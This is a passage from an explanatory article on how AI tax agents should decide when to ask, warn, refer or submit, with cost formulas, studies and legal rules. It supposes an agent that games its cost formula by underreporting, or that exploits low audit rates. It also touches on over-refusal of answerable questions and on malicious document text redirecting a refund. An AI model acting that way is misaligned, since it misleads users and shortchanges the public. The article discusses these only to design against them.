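The underlying ideas are older. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) uses the name Chow's rule, after work published in 1970, for the trade-off between an error and a rejection with a fixed penalty. Economists and statisticians had already defined the value of information, which is how much an answer improves a decision on average.

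*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) turns that definition into a procedure for language-model agents. The model lists the possible answers to a question and estimates how likely each is. For each answer, the software works out the best action and its expected value. It then averages these values, subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question, and asks only if the result is positive. In tests that included medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, the procedure matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence threshold in 18 of 20 conditions.

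The *r* in the freelancer's formula summarizes this procedure in one number. The full procedure is better at identifying useless questions. If the agent would enter the same figure whatever the student said about a scholarship, asking about it is useless, however unsure the agent is.

A question is also worth less if the user can easily correct the agent afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that takes this into account, and by its estimates, acting first and accepting a correction was often as good as asking. On a separate household-planning task without such corrections, the method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions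 as they reasoned more.

A tax agent can put its best guess in a draft if the user is likely to notice a mistake. A freelancer may recognize a wrong client name at once, but probably won't spot a misapplied depreciation rule. Correcting a return after submission requires an amended return, so the agent should settle its remaining questions before filing.

A model that is better at tax isn't necessarily better at choosing between submitting, asking and referring. Lei and colleagues gave each question in their benchmark its own penalty for error, and also penalized models for refusing questions they could have answered. GPT-5.6 Sol got 75% of the answerable questions right and Gemini 3.6 Flash got 62%. But Gemini refused 92% of the questions that called for a refusal, compared with 62% for Sol, and scored higher overall, with 0.82 to Sol's 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1.

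### Putting a price on errors and abstentions

A study of tax calculations shows how much the size of errors matters. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested models on 100 invented cases. Each asked how much tax a person owed under nine lightly edited sections of the US tax code. An answer was right only if it matched the correct tax to the nearest dollar. The researchers priced each result as follows:

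- If the system overstated the tax, the cost was the full overstatement.
- If it understated the tax by more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct amount, whichever was greater, the cost was 20% of the understatement.
- A smaller understatement cost nothing.
- An abstention cost $270, the IRS's figure for what an average American spends on filing.

The average over all 100 cases is the break-even price, the minimum a company would have to charge per return if it paid for its system's errors and sent the cases the system abstained on to a professional. This excludes the cost of running the model, which was under $1 a question.

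| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain on every case | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270 |
| o3 answers directly | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 ± $2,637.94 |
| o3 writes a logic program | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 ± $22.16 |
| GPT-5 writes one with worked rules and examples | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 ± $10.34 |
| The same, with a required second matching answer | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 ± $13.84 |

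The ranges are 90% confidence intervals. OpenAI's o3 wrote a logic program by translating the tax rules and the facts into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and a separate engine calculated the tax. If the program failed or ran for more than 10 seconds, the system abstained. GPT-5 only had to translate the facts, because people had already translated the rules by hand. It was also given the five most similar solved cases.

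When o3 answered directly, it was right more than half the time, but its errors averaged about $14,600 each, and using it this way cost over 20 times as much as sending everyone to a professional. When it wrote a program instead, it made about a third as many errors and they averaged about $136, so most of the saving came from smaller errors.

Requiring a second matching answer reduced GPT-5's errors from nine to six but raised the price. The cause is visible in the arithmetic. Abstentions account for $13.50 of the $15.78 and $27 of the $29.28, which leaves $2.28 for errors in both cases. The second answer apparently removed only errors that cost nothing under the formula, while adding five abstentions at $270 each. The two intervals overlap, so the difference could still be chance. (The paper's discussion credits the $15.78 to the method with two matching answers, but the results table gives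 that method $29.28.)

Requiring a second, matching answer seems to have helped with an older model, GPT-4.1. With the same worked rules and examples, GPT-4.1 got 87 cases right, one more than GPT-5, but its break-even price was $247.99 because a few of its errors were very expensive. Requiring two matching answers cut the price to $40.08, though the $247.99 figure is uncertain by more than $340 either way. When developers test a second check, they should therefore measure the cost of the errors it removes as well as their number.

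These models are dated, and current ones may make fewer or smaller errors. The cases also supplied every fact, so the systems never had to decide whether to ask the taxpayer.

The formula is a flawed training objective because an agent that minimized the expected cost would learn to choose the lower figure whenever it was unsure. Suppose the correct tax is equally likely to be $10,000 or $14,000. Entering $14,000 has an expected cost of $2,000, because half the time it overstates the tax by $4,000. Entering $10,000 has an expected cost of zero, because a $4,000 understatement is too small to count.

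### Why the agent should ignore the chance of an audit

The IRS doesn't find every large understatement, though both the freelancer's example and the study apply the penalty as if it did. IRS's *Compliance presence* reports 497,621 closed examinations in fiscal year 2025, while WICPA's *IRS highlights achievements in 2025 Data Book report* (2026) says the agency processed almost 162.8 million individual returns. Some of the examinations covered other kinds of return, so most individuals face an audit risk well below 1%.

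If the agent took this into account and assumed a 1% chance of an audit, the freelancer's expected penalty, and so *L*, would drop from $1,200 to $12. Asking about the fact would be worthwhile only if the chance of an error exceeded 10/(0.8 × 12), or about 104%, so the agent would never ask, even if it were certain that the entry was wrong.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for written advice* (2014), a practitioner who gives written tax advice must not take into account the possibility that the IRS won't audit the return or raise the issue. Under its *Substantial understatement of income tax*, the chance of escaping an audit is also "not relevant" to whether a claim has enough legal support to avoid a penalty.

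The rules do let practitioners consider the chance of a settlement. The Tax Adviser explains that the Treasury dropped an earlier ban on this because the client may need to know about real uncertainty over a settlement. The distinction between settlements and audits makes sense because a settlement usually reflects how strong each side's case is. An adviser who relies on the chance of an audit is only telling the client how likely they are to get away with a mistake.

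These rules bind practitioners, so they don't directly cover an agent that someone uses at home. But if even practitioners, who owe their clients loyalty, may not rely on the chance that there won't be an audit, a developer can hardly defend an agent that does.

The public also loses money to underpaid tax when an audit is unlikely. If the IRS misses 99% of $6,000 underpayments, the public loses an average of $5,940 on each, and other taxpayers have to make up the money or go without what it would have bought. One person's mistake is too small to notice, but an agent applies the same rule to all its users. If it had a million users and made this error on 1% of their returns, the unpaid tax would come to $60 million.

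The user can be worse off too. The freelancer signs the return believing it is right, and never agreed to risk an audit. If the agent had mentioned its doubt, an honest freelancer would probably have checked.

Audit rates are a poor guide to the risk of detection. The IRS can catch the student's mistake without an audit because it has the college's form, but it has no such form for many cash payments. An agent that decided how careful to be based on the true chance of detection would take less care with figures the IRS had only from the user than with figures it could already check against another source.

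The standards of an agent that followed audit rates would also vary with the user's income and the IRS's budget. For tax year 2021, the IRS examined 6.6% of individuals who reported income of at least $10 million and 0.9% of those who reported between $1 million and $5 million. For the same possible $6,000 factual error, the agent would question a user in the higher group if its doubt exceeded about 16%, but would never question a user in the lower group. According to CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35 percent in FY 2025*, new audits of individual returns fell by 30% in a single year. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* reports that examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 in late 2024 to 17,517 by January 2026. The agent would have become more careless over that period, although its users owed the same tax.

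The assumed level of enforcement can change which system a developer prefers. Theodoro and Theodoro compared an AI agent with a program of fixed rules. The program caught most inconsistencies in the filings but couldn't catch errors of judgment, such as claiming a credit the company didn't qualify for. At a 5% probability of enforcement, the agent cost about 5,090 reais more per company than the program. At 40%, it cost about 3,330 reais less, though that difference could be due to chance. These figures don't show how good the agent was, because it could read a file that revealed the types of planted error.

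A developer should therefore calculate *L* as though the authority will find every error. Some users will find this too cautious. The extra cost is small for a $10 question, but a $270 referral is harder to justify to someone who would probably never have paid the penalty. The agent can let the user decide whether to pay for the referral, as long as it doesn't offer the low audit rate as a reason to submit.

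Even then, the formula gives almost no weight to errors that carry no penalty. The student's $2,000 credit is too small for the automatic penalty, so if the student wasn't negligent, *L* is close to zero and the agent would submit on a guess. The developer can count the unpaid $2,000 as a loss to the public, which would make it worthwhile to ask when the chance of error is above about 0.6%. A simpler safeguard is to require a minimum confidence for every entry the agent submits, regardless of the formula's result.

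### Errors that make the user overpay

If the agent makes the user pay too much tax, the excess belongs in *L*, because the user never owed it. If the agent leaves out the $2,000 credit when the student qualifies for it, the student loses $2,000, whereas wrongly claiming it would bring a penalty of at most $400 on top of the tax. If the doubt concerns a fact and a question costs $10, the agent should ask when the chance of omitting a valid credit is above about 0.6%, or the chance of claiming an invalid one is above about 3%.

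Leaving out anything doubtful is therefore not a safe default. If there is a 70% chance that the student qualifies, omitting the credit has an expected cost of $1,400, while claiming it has an expected penalty of at most $120. Asking about the scholarship is better than either, because it costs only $10.

The student could recover some of the money by amending the return, so the full $2,000 that Jurayj and colleagues would count as the loss may be too high. But the student first has to notice the missed credit, often without the letter from the IRS that an underpayment may bring. Amending isn't easy either. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* lists delayed refunds and confusing refusal notices for amended returns first among taxpayers' most serious problems. If the student has a 50% chance of getting the money back, *L* is still $1,000, and the threshold rises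 to only 1.25%.

### Users who cannot absorb a loss

The formula counts $1,200 as the same loss for everyone and relies on good and bad results averaging out. Both are reasonable for a broker who files thousands of entries a year, but a person files only one return, and an unexpected bill may mean missing the rent.

A late bill can hurt such a user even when it is for tax they owed all along. Suppose the freelancer spends the $6,000 before the IRS finds the error, then has to borrow $7,200 for a year at 25% to pay the tax and the penalty. The loan costs $1,800 in interest, which raises the avoidable loss from $1,200 to $3,000. The agent should now ask about a fact when the chance of error is above about 0.4%, instead of 1%, and refer a point of law when it is above about 10%, instead of 25%.

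But a user who can't afford the penalty may not be able to afford a $270 referral either. If a qualified volunteer could settle the point of law for free, and the visit took $40 worth of the freelancer's time, the agent should refer when the chance of an error is above about 3.5%, even with the original $1,200 penalty. Asking the freelancer about the law would then never be the best choice. An agent should therefore find out what help the user can get before it estimates the cost of a referral.

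Delayed refunds also hurt some users more than others. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026) reported that identity theft victims had waited more than 21 months on average for the IRS to resolve their cases and pay their refunds, and warned that such delays can cause or worsen hardship, particularly for people on lower incomes. An overpayment may therefore leave a poorer user short of money for months.

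Jurayj and colleagues note that the costs of errors weigh more heavily on lower-income communities, partly because IRS audits of those groups often succeed. An agent that assumed the same average loss for every user would ask too few questions of the people a mistake would hurt most.

The agent can't identify these people from income alone, since someone with a high income may have no savings. LookOut let its users set the values of the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. Few taxpayers could put a number on *L*, but most could say whether they could pay an unexpected $1,000 bill within a month. The agent can ask that once, at the start, and lower its thresholds for anyone who says no.

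## Tell the user what is uncertain

A useful warning about an uncertain entry lets the user correct it, or keep it knowing the risk. The warning includes the entry, the assumption behind it, the alternative, the difference in money, the possible penalty, and what would settle the question.

Suppose an agent deducts $5,000 on a freelancer's return for a home office. The freelancer can generally claim this only for space used regularly and exclusively for business, and a photograph among the uploaded documents shows a bed in the room. A poor notice might read:

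> Some deductions on this return may be inaccurate (confidence: 78%). AI can make mistakes, so please review your return carefully before filing.

A better one would be:

> Schedule C, line 30: $5,000 for your home office. This assumes that you use the spare room only for work, but your photo shows a bed in it. If guests sleep there, you can't claim the deduction, and your tax goes up by about $1,500. If you claim it wrongly, you will owe the $1,500 plus interest, and perhaps a $300 penalty. Do you use the room for anything besides work? Yes / No / I'm not sure

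After reading the first notice, the freelancer would have to check every deduction without knowing what to look for. In the second, the agent asks about one fact that the freelancer knows and the agent doesn't, and shows how much depends on the answer. The agent says "perhaps" about the penalty because, for an error this small, it depends on negligence.

The "I'm not sure" option matters because people become reluctant to admit ignorance when an AI system offers an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which merely making AI advice available nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold an answer. A freelancer who sees $5,000 already filled in may feel the same pressure to agree.

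The better notice leaves out the confidence figure because the freelancer can answer the question without it. The agent needs the figure to decide whether to ask.

### Whether stated confidence helps people reject wrong answers

People want to know how confident an AI system is, but recent experiments give little sign that telling them helps them reject wrong answers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a chatbot's answer to a gardening, mathematical or medical question. Most participants also saw a label, percentage or phrase indicating high or low confidence. They rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence ones 3.62. Correct and incorrect answers received the same two averages, so stated confidence affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. The researchers had paired confidence with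 right and wrong answers alike, so it couldn't have helped anyone tell them apart. They also asked only for opinions and did not test whether people would act on the answers.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured what 192 people decided when given eight hard medical questions and a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

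| What people saw with the answer | Wrong answers they accepted | Their final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 52% | 65% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays led people to accept fewer wrong answers, and the differences in the last column could be due to chance. Scores for each step also made people check less. They clicked a link for 32% of answers, down from 56%, and searched the web for 25%, down from 34%. The model, GPT-4o mini, was an older one, and models are often overconfident when they are wrong, so the scores may have given people little useful information.

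The wording of a hedge may affect how well it works. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal mention of uncertainty worked less well. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which hedging made people warier of both good and bad answers, so they accepted fewer answers without becoming more accurate.

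The same paper suggests why confidence scores often fail. In another study it reviews, people struggled with the cases in which the AI system had low confidence, so knowing about the doubt didn't help them resolve it. The freelancer is more able to resolve the agent's doubt, because it concerns their own spare room. None of these experiments tested a notice about the reader's own affairs, so a developer should test whether such notices work better.

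#### Numbers or words

Some users will still want to know how sure the agent is. Listeners tend to prefer numbers, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), and most of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels. But the interviewees disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

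An agent that gives a number should therefore explain what it means, for example by saying "About 8 in 10 entries like this one turn out to be right." The figure should be the agent's corrected confidence, not the number the model states. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) studied one model in situations that called for doubt. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it had to give a number.

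If the agent uses words to express uncertainty, "likely" and "unlikely" are fairly safe. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that people broadly agree on what most such words mean, but that "possible" is a notable exception.

Overstated confidence does further harm. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people felt surer of their own decisions when the AI system's certainty was high. When Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer was right, trust fell furthest among those who had seen a wrong answer marked as high confidence.

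### General disclaimers and too many warnings

A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" does little. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people handle errors by AI systems and found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, medical students who saw a standard warning followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as much as students who saw none. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study they helped people find errors in three kinds of task. A tax agent that often gets the medical deduction wrong should say so beside that deduction.

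Warning the user about every entry that is less than certain can fail too. The earlier agent had 100 entries, 80 of them 99% likely to be right and 20 of them 70% likely. If it warns about all 100, about 93 of the warnings will be on correct entries, and a user who checks the first ten and finds nothing wrong will probably stop there. If it warns only about the 20, about six of the warnings should be on entries that are wrong.

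The agent can shorten the list further by combining doubts that have the same cause. If two credits depend on whether a child lived with the user, the agent needs to ask only one question. It can then sort the remaining doubts by expected loss, so that a 5% chance of losing $1,200 comes before a 40% chance of losing $3.

Users may treat the absence of a warning as a guarantee, just as the interviewee treated high confidence as one. In this example, the 80 unmarked entries still contain an expected 0.8 errors. The agent should say how it checked those entries, for instance that it compared each figure with an uploaded document but did not look for income missing from the documents.

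### When the doubt is about the law

The freelancer can't settle a disputed point of law by recalling a fact, so they need to know how strong the position is. US tax law has a scale for this. Its three main levels, from weakest to strongest, are reasonable basis, substantial authority and more likely than not.

The Code of Federal Regulations defines only the last numerically, as a greater than 50% likelihood that the position would be upheld. Practitioners have assigned rough percentages to the others. The table compares the percentages in *Tax Return Positions, Penalties, and Penalty Defenses* (Federal Bar Association, 2022), a presentation by a panel of practitioners, with those in *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion Standards* (2019), by the tax lawyer Wood.

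| Level | Test in the regulations | Federal Bar Association | Wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | Reasonably based on legal authority, and more than merely arguable | At least 20% | About 33% |
| Substantial authority | Support that is substantial in relation to the authority against | At least 40% | About 40% |
| More likely than not | Greater than 50% likelihood of success | Over 50% | Over 50% |

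These percentages are conventions, and they vary even within one firm. Wood LLP's *Seven Reasons* puts reasonable basis at 20% or 25%. The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions* points out that substantial authority has no official percentage. But under the regulations, opposite treatments of the same item can both have substantial authority, which would be impossible if the standard required better than even odds.

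#### Disclosing the doubt to the IRS

The strength of an entry's legal support determines whether the user can avoid a penalty by telling the IRS about the doubt. An entry with substantial authority doesn't count towards a substantial understatement, even if the user doesn't disclose it. An entry with only a reasonable basis is left out only if the user discloses it, usually on Form 8275. An entry without a reasonable basis counts even if the user discloses it.

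If the freelancer's earlier $6,000 understatement came entirely from a legal position with a reasonable basis, and the freelancer had disclosed that position, the $1,200 penalty would not apply. A reasonable basis also rules out negligence, according to the Federal Bar Association panel. The freelancer would still owe the tax and interest.

Disclosing only some of the doubtful entries can be enough. If two positions each understated the tax by $3,000, disclosing one would leave only $3,000 counted toward the $5,000 threshold.

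The IRS's *Instructions for Form 8275* (2024) call for much of what a good notice contains: the item, its line and amount, the relevant facts, and the nature of the possible dispute. The agent can draft the form from its notice but must attach the form to the return, because a letter with the same information doesn't count. If a position contradicts a regulation, the user needs Form 8275-R instead. Some entries need neither form. For example, a taxpayer who fully completes the gifts section of Schedule A and attaches any required forms has generally disclosed a charitable deduction.

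Disclosure doesn't excuse missing records, an overstated valuation or a tax shelter. It also doesn't replace asking the user about the spare room, because the law there is clear and only a fact is missing.

Some users will hesitate to point the IRS to a doubtful entry. That choice is theirs, but they can't make it if they don't know about the form. According to The Tax Adviser, practitioners must tell clients which penalties are reasonably likely and how disclosure could avoid them. The developer of an agent for home users should give those users the same information.

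#### Why a model's probability is not legal support

An agent that is 45% confident in an entry has not shown that the entry has substantial authority, even though 45% is above the 40% that practitioners associate with that standard. The agent's figure estimates how often entries like this one are right. Substantial authority depends on the statutes, regulations, rulings and court cases for and against the position.

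An agent's confidence in a position can differ widely from the legal support for it. If the agent is only 45% sure that no one sleeps in the spare room, its doubt is about a fact rather than legal authority. It could also be 90% confident in a deduction that many websites recommend but no statute or ruling supports, or only 20% confident in a well-supported position because it missed a favourable court case.

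Under the regulations, the taxpayer's belief is irrelevant to whether substantial authority exists. The sources cited in a tax professional's written opinion may be authority, but the opinion itself is not, so a model's opinion can hardly be authority either.

The agent should therefore list the authorities on both sides and let a professional judge the level. It can do much of the preparation by checking whether a court has overruled each case and how closely its facts match the user's. It should also note the type and age of each document, since a private letter ruling (the IRS's answer to one taxpayer) generally carries very little weight after ten years.

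Users may not welcome arguments against their position. Wood describes clients who cross out the worrying parts of a draft opinion. But a taxpayer can rely on advice as a defence against penalties only if it considers all the pertinent facts, so the one-sided opinion these clients want may protect them less.

### Trace each figure to its document and rule

The agent can find many of its doubts by keeping a record of where each figure came from. For the home office, the record might look like this:

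- Rent of $24,000, from the lease, page 1
- Utilities of $1,000, from twelve bills
- Business share of 20%, from the floor plan
- Deduction of 20% × $25,000 = $5,000, under section 280A of the tax code
- Use only for work, which section 280A also requires: no source

The last line is the reason for the notice. TaxLab's rules link each field to the facts it needs and to an official source, which shows how a developer could build such records for a whole return.

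The agent should show the user the relevant words or figures from each document, as well as a link. Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted excerpts tied to particular claims, because checking a link takes effort and some had followed links to pages that didn't exist. Blanchard and colleagues found that providing sources was one of the more reliable ways to reduce reliance on wrong answers, because sources make checking easier. The agent's software should confirm that every quoted figure appears in the document.

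For calculations, the best record is a program that someone else can rerun, with its version and inputs saved. An accountant can change the business share to 15% and see how the tax changes. The agent can use the same program to calculate the return with and without the deduction, then report the $1,500 difference in its notice. Rerunning the program checks the calculation but doesn't check the floor plan.

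A model's account of its own reasoning is weaker evidence. The model may have written it after reaching the answer, and even text generated while working may not reflect how it got there. Such accounts can also persuade people to accept wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people hard science and mathematics problems that most couldn't solve, with AI answers that were right half the time. People who saw only the answer accepted about 53% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an explanation supporting the answer accepted about 58%, and those who saw arguments for and against it accepted about 47%. Each group had only 25 people, so the differences are uncertain.

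People who saw the model's full reasoning judged 60% of the answers correctly, the same share as those who saw both sides. But they accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers, including about 55% of the wrong ones. If an agent does explain a doubtful entry in its own words, it should include the best argument against it, such as the bed in the photograph.

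## Obtain a confirmation that the user understands

A confirmation is the user's approval of a specific entry, or of the whole filing, before the agent submits it. US tax law requires one for every electronic return. Under Publication 1345, the IRS rulebook for electronic filing, the taxpayer must sign and date a declaration before anyone transmits the return. The taxpayer declares, under penalty of perjury, that the return is true, correct and complete.

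### What a signature covers

A person who files from home with tax software usually signs by typing a PIN after reviewing the completed return. If an accountant's firm enters the PIN for a client, the client must review the return and sign Form 8879 before the firm submits the return. One spouse may not enter an absent spouse's PIN on a joint return.

An agent that controls a browser should stop at the declaration page and leave the PIN to the user, even though the agent could type it. The declaration is the user's own statement that he or she has checked the return.

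Form 8879 does little to help the client check the return. In the IRS draft of the December 2026 revision, the client declares having "examined a copy" of the return, but the form lists only five totals: adjusted gross income, total tax, tax withheld, refund and amount owed. If the agent wrongly claims the student's tuition credit, the refund on the form will be too large, but the credit won't appear there, so the client has to find it in the return. Wood warns in *Penalties Of Perjury And IRS* that signing without reading won't excuse a taxpayer from penalties.

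The taxpayer must sign again if, after the first signature, total income or adjusted gross income changes by more than $50, or total tax, tax withheld, refund or amount owed changes by more than $14. Removing a home-office deduction worth $1,500 in tax would require a new signature, but a $3 correction from the tax table would not. Two large changes that cancel each other out might not require one either. A developer should set a stricter rule and have the software lock the return once the user signs, so that the agent can't change any entry without showing it to the user again.

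### The rule on errors made with an electronic agent

Another US law, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), deals directly with mistakes people make when using automated systems. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote it as a model for states to enact. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

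Section 10 lets an individual undo the effect of an error they made while dealing with another person's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly report the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning anything they received, and not have benefited from it. A company can't remove this right through its terms of service.

Suppose a tax service sells professional reviews for $270 each, and a freelancer types 11 instead of 1. If the service's program charges for 11 reviews without giving the freelancer a chance to correct the number, the freelancer can use section 10 to get out of the order.

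The section is much less useful when an agent files a wrong return:

- It covers the individual's error, not the program's. If the agent misreads a wage statement, the official comments call this a system error and generally leave it to the contract and the law of mistake.
- It covers dealings with someone else's program. The Act treats a program as a tool of the person who uses it, and that person answers for what it does even if nobody reviewed it.
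- It covers individuals, so an importer that is a company can't use it.
- It undoes a transaction with another party. It does not cancel a tax, a duty or a penalty.

It is also unclear whose tool a tax agent is when a vendor hosts it and a freelancer instructs it. The 1999 comments say that programs might one day act autonomously, and they leave the courts to adapt the definition.

The comments recommend a confirmation screen that repeats what the person entered, and explain that section 10 no longer protects the person once they have had that chance to correct it. A vendor therefore benefits from adding the screen even if its users click through without reading it.

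### When to interrupt

If the user checks the return only at the end, an early mistake may already have affected many other entries. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied when an agent should pause. They first watched eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as planning travel and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When a result looked wrong, people usually went through the same four steps:

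1. Confirm: they compared the result with what they wanted.
2. Diagnose: they went back through the agent's work to find the first mistake.
3. Correct: they told the agent how to fix it.
4. Redo: they waited while the agent repeated its work from that point.

The researchers built a model that uses this pattern to place checkpoints. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and makes a mistake at step 2. It has to redo nine steps if the user first checks after step 10, but only four if the user checks after step 5. However, every checkpoint takes the user's time, even when nothing is wrong.

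To make this trade-off, the model uses the chance that each step is right and the time it takes to confirm, diagnose and redo a step. If every step is right with probability *p*, the probability that the first mistake comes at step *m* after the last checkpoint is *p*^(*m*−1)(1 − *p*). The model weights the time lost to each possible mistake by that mistake's probability and adds the time for the check. It then works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time.

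In the main experiment, 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Most runs contained an error of a kind that real agents had made. The average task took 229 seconds with the model's checkpoints and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end, a saving of 13.54%. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

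Checkpoints reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error occurred early in the task and by about 2% when it occurred in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it occurred late. A tax agent should therefore confirm basic facts, such as who lives in the household and where the income came from, before it calculates anything from them.

The model minimizes time and doesn't account for penalties, so it would treat a misspelled street name and a missing form for foreign gifts as equally serious if they took equally long to fix. Zhou and colleagues suggest including other costs, such as money, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions no matter how accurate the agent is. A developer could include these costs by adding the expected loss from a wrong entry to the time needed to redo it.

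Another assumption of the model is that users recognize a mistake when they see one. In the first study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. A freelancer looking at a depreciation schedule would probably miss more. Each participant in the main experiment completed only seven short tasks, so the experiment couldn't show whether people stop reading the checkpoints after months of using an agent.

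### Which actions need approval

Some actions need approval because the user can't reverse them. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a Microsoft research agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its developers label each type of action in advance:

| Label | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | The agent goes ahead |
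| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | A language model decides whether the user must approve |
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | The user must approve |

These labels treat "Next" and "Submit" on a tax website the same way because both are buttons, so a language model would decide whether to ask the user before filing. The developer of a tax agent should instead label submission, signature and payment as always irreversible.

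Even then, the test would miss most wrong entries. The user can still correct a figure in a draft, so the agent would enter a wrong wage without asking. It would ask only before submitting the form, when the wrong figure might be several pages back.

Twelve people tried the system. Half thought that adding an item to a shopping cart didn't need approval, but several wanted to approve payments. Four wanted a third choice besides approving or rejecting, and two preferred to answer several questions in one interruption. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium ticket prices from an unofficial site but decided to trust it.

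#### Limiting what the model can do after approval

A user's approval is of little use if the agent can then do something other than what the user approved. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) proposes a design that prevents this, based on a system Wu led at Apple. Sales staff asked the system questions about sales and stock in ordinary language. A language model helped work out what they wanted, and conventional software matched the request to one of a few thousand question templates. If no template fitted, the system declined to answer. Otherwise, it restated the question, and if the user agreed, conventional software ran the query. The language model could word the reply but could not produce the number in it.

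Wu extends the rule to actions. A component that can fabricate may influence which action the system proposes, but never which action it executes. Wu has not built this version, so it remains untested. On a tax return, it could work as follows:

1. The model proposes an entry and shows its source.
2. The user confirms or corrects it.
3. A tax program calculates the return from the confirmed entries.
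4. Separate software submits that exact return, and refuses to submit if anything has changed.

The model then couldn't change the bank account for the refund after the user approved it, whether by mistake or because of malicious text in a document. But the design doesn't stop the user from approving a wrong proposal. If the model misreads a wage of $33,400 as $38,400 and the user approves it, the software will file the wrong wage.

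Wu acknowledges that users may agree carelessly, and argues that confirming a financial figure without stating its basis is worse than no confirmation, because it gives false assurance. For example, "Home office: $5,000. Correct?" leaves out the assumption that no one sleeps in the room.

### When approval becomes automatic

How often users approve an agent's wrong proposals is a better measure of whether they are reading than how often they approve proposals overall. If 95 of 100 proposals are right, a careful user will approve 95 of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading. Researchers can measure how often users approve wrong proposals in experiments on pre-filled tax returns, because they know the right answers.

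Fonseca and Grimshaw, in *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?*, gave 554 UK workers the income and expenses of an invented taxpayer and asked them to complete a tax return online. Their pay was the invented taxpayer's income after tax and any fine, so they lost money if they overstated the income and could gain by understating it. The researchers varied what was already in the field for self-employment income:

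| Field when the participant opened it | Result |
|---|---|
| Blank | 75% entered the right figure, and very few overpaid tax |
| Right figure | 99% submitted the right figure |
| Figure too high | 40% overpaid tax |
| Figure too low | More participants underpaid tax than with a blank field |

The overpayments are the clearest sign that participants approved figures automatically. Of the 35 people who overpaid when the figure was too high, 28 had left it unchanged. They had the correct figures in front of them, and the mistake cost each of them about £5 in a study where the average participant earned less than £30.

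The results for the low figure are harder to interpret because people gained money by accepting it. Of the 43 people who underpaid, 15 accepted the wrong figure but completed the rest of the return honestly. The others made at least one false entry of their own. An agent that enters too little income may therefore mislead some users and tempt others to underpay deliberately.

Asking people to confirm each figure may not help them catch errors that understate what they owe. In another experiment, which NIAS's *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance* summarizes, Wilco van Dijk and colleagues asked some participants to confirm the accuracy of every amount they reported. This increased correct reporting only when the pre-filled return overstated what they owed. It did not help when the return understated what they owed, which is the kind of error that leads to penalties.

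Users may also overlook what a return leaves out. Fonseca and Grimshaw cite a study of Finnish taxpayers by Kotakorpi and Laamanen, who found that people with pre-filled returns became less likely to claim deductions that weren't already on the form. An agent that misses a deduction can't count on its user to add it.

In these experiments, a real or simulated tax authority had filled in the forms, and people may trust an AI agent more or less than they trust a tax authority. Real users have more money at stake than the participants did, but they rarely have a page of correct figures to compare with the return.

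### Remedies for automatic approval

Adding another click is a poor remedy. Fonseca and Grimshaw tested three additions to the form with the low figure. When participants had to tick a box before changing the figure, fewer completed the return correctly than without the box. Others saw a constant message that most people in their position reported more than 40,000 and that lower amounts were more likely to lead to an audit. The message had no discernible effect on accuracy, though participants who saw it and reported correctly took over 90 seconds longer.

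A third group saw the same message only if they tried to submit less than 40,000, and this did increase correct reporting. The wording was identical, so the increase came from the timing. An agent should interrupt when an answer conflicts with something specific, such as a document or last year's return, rather than show the same reminder on every page.

#### Leaving doubtful fields blank

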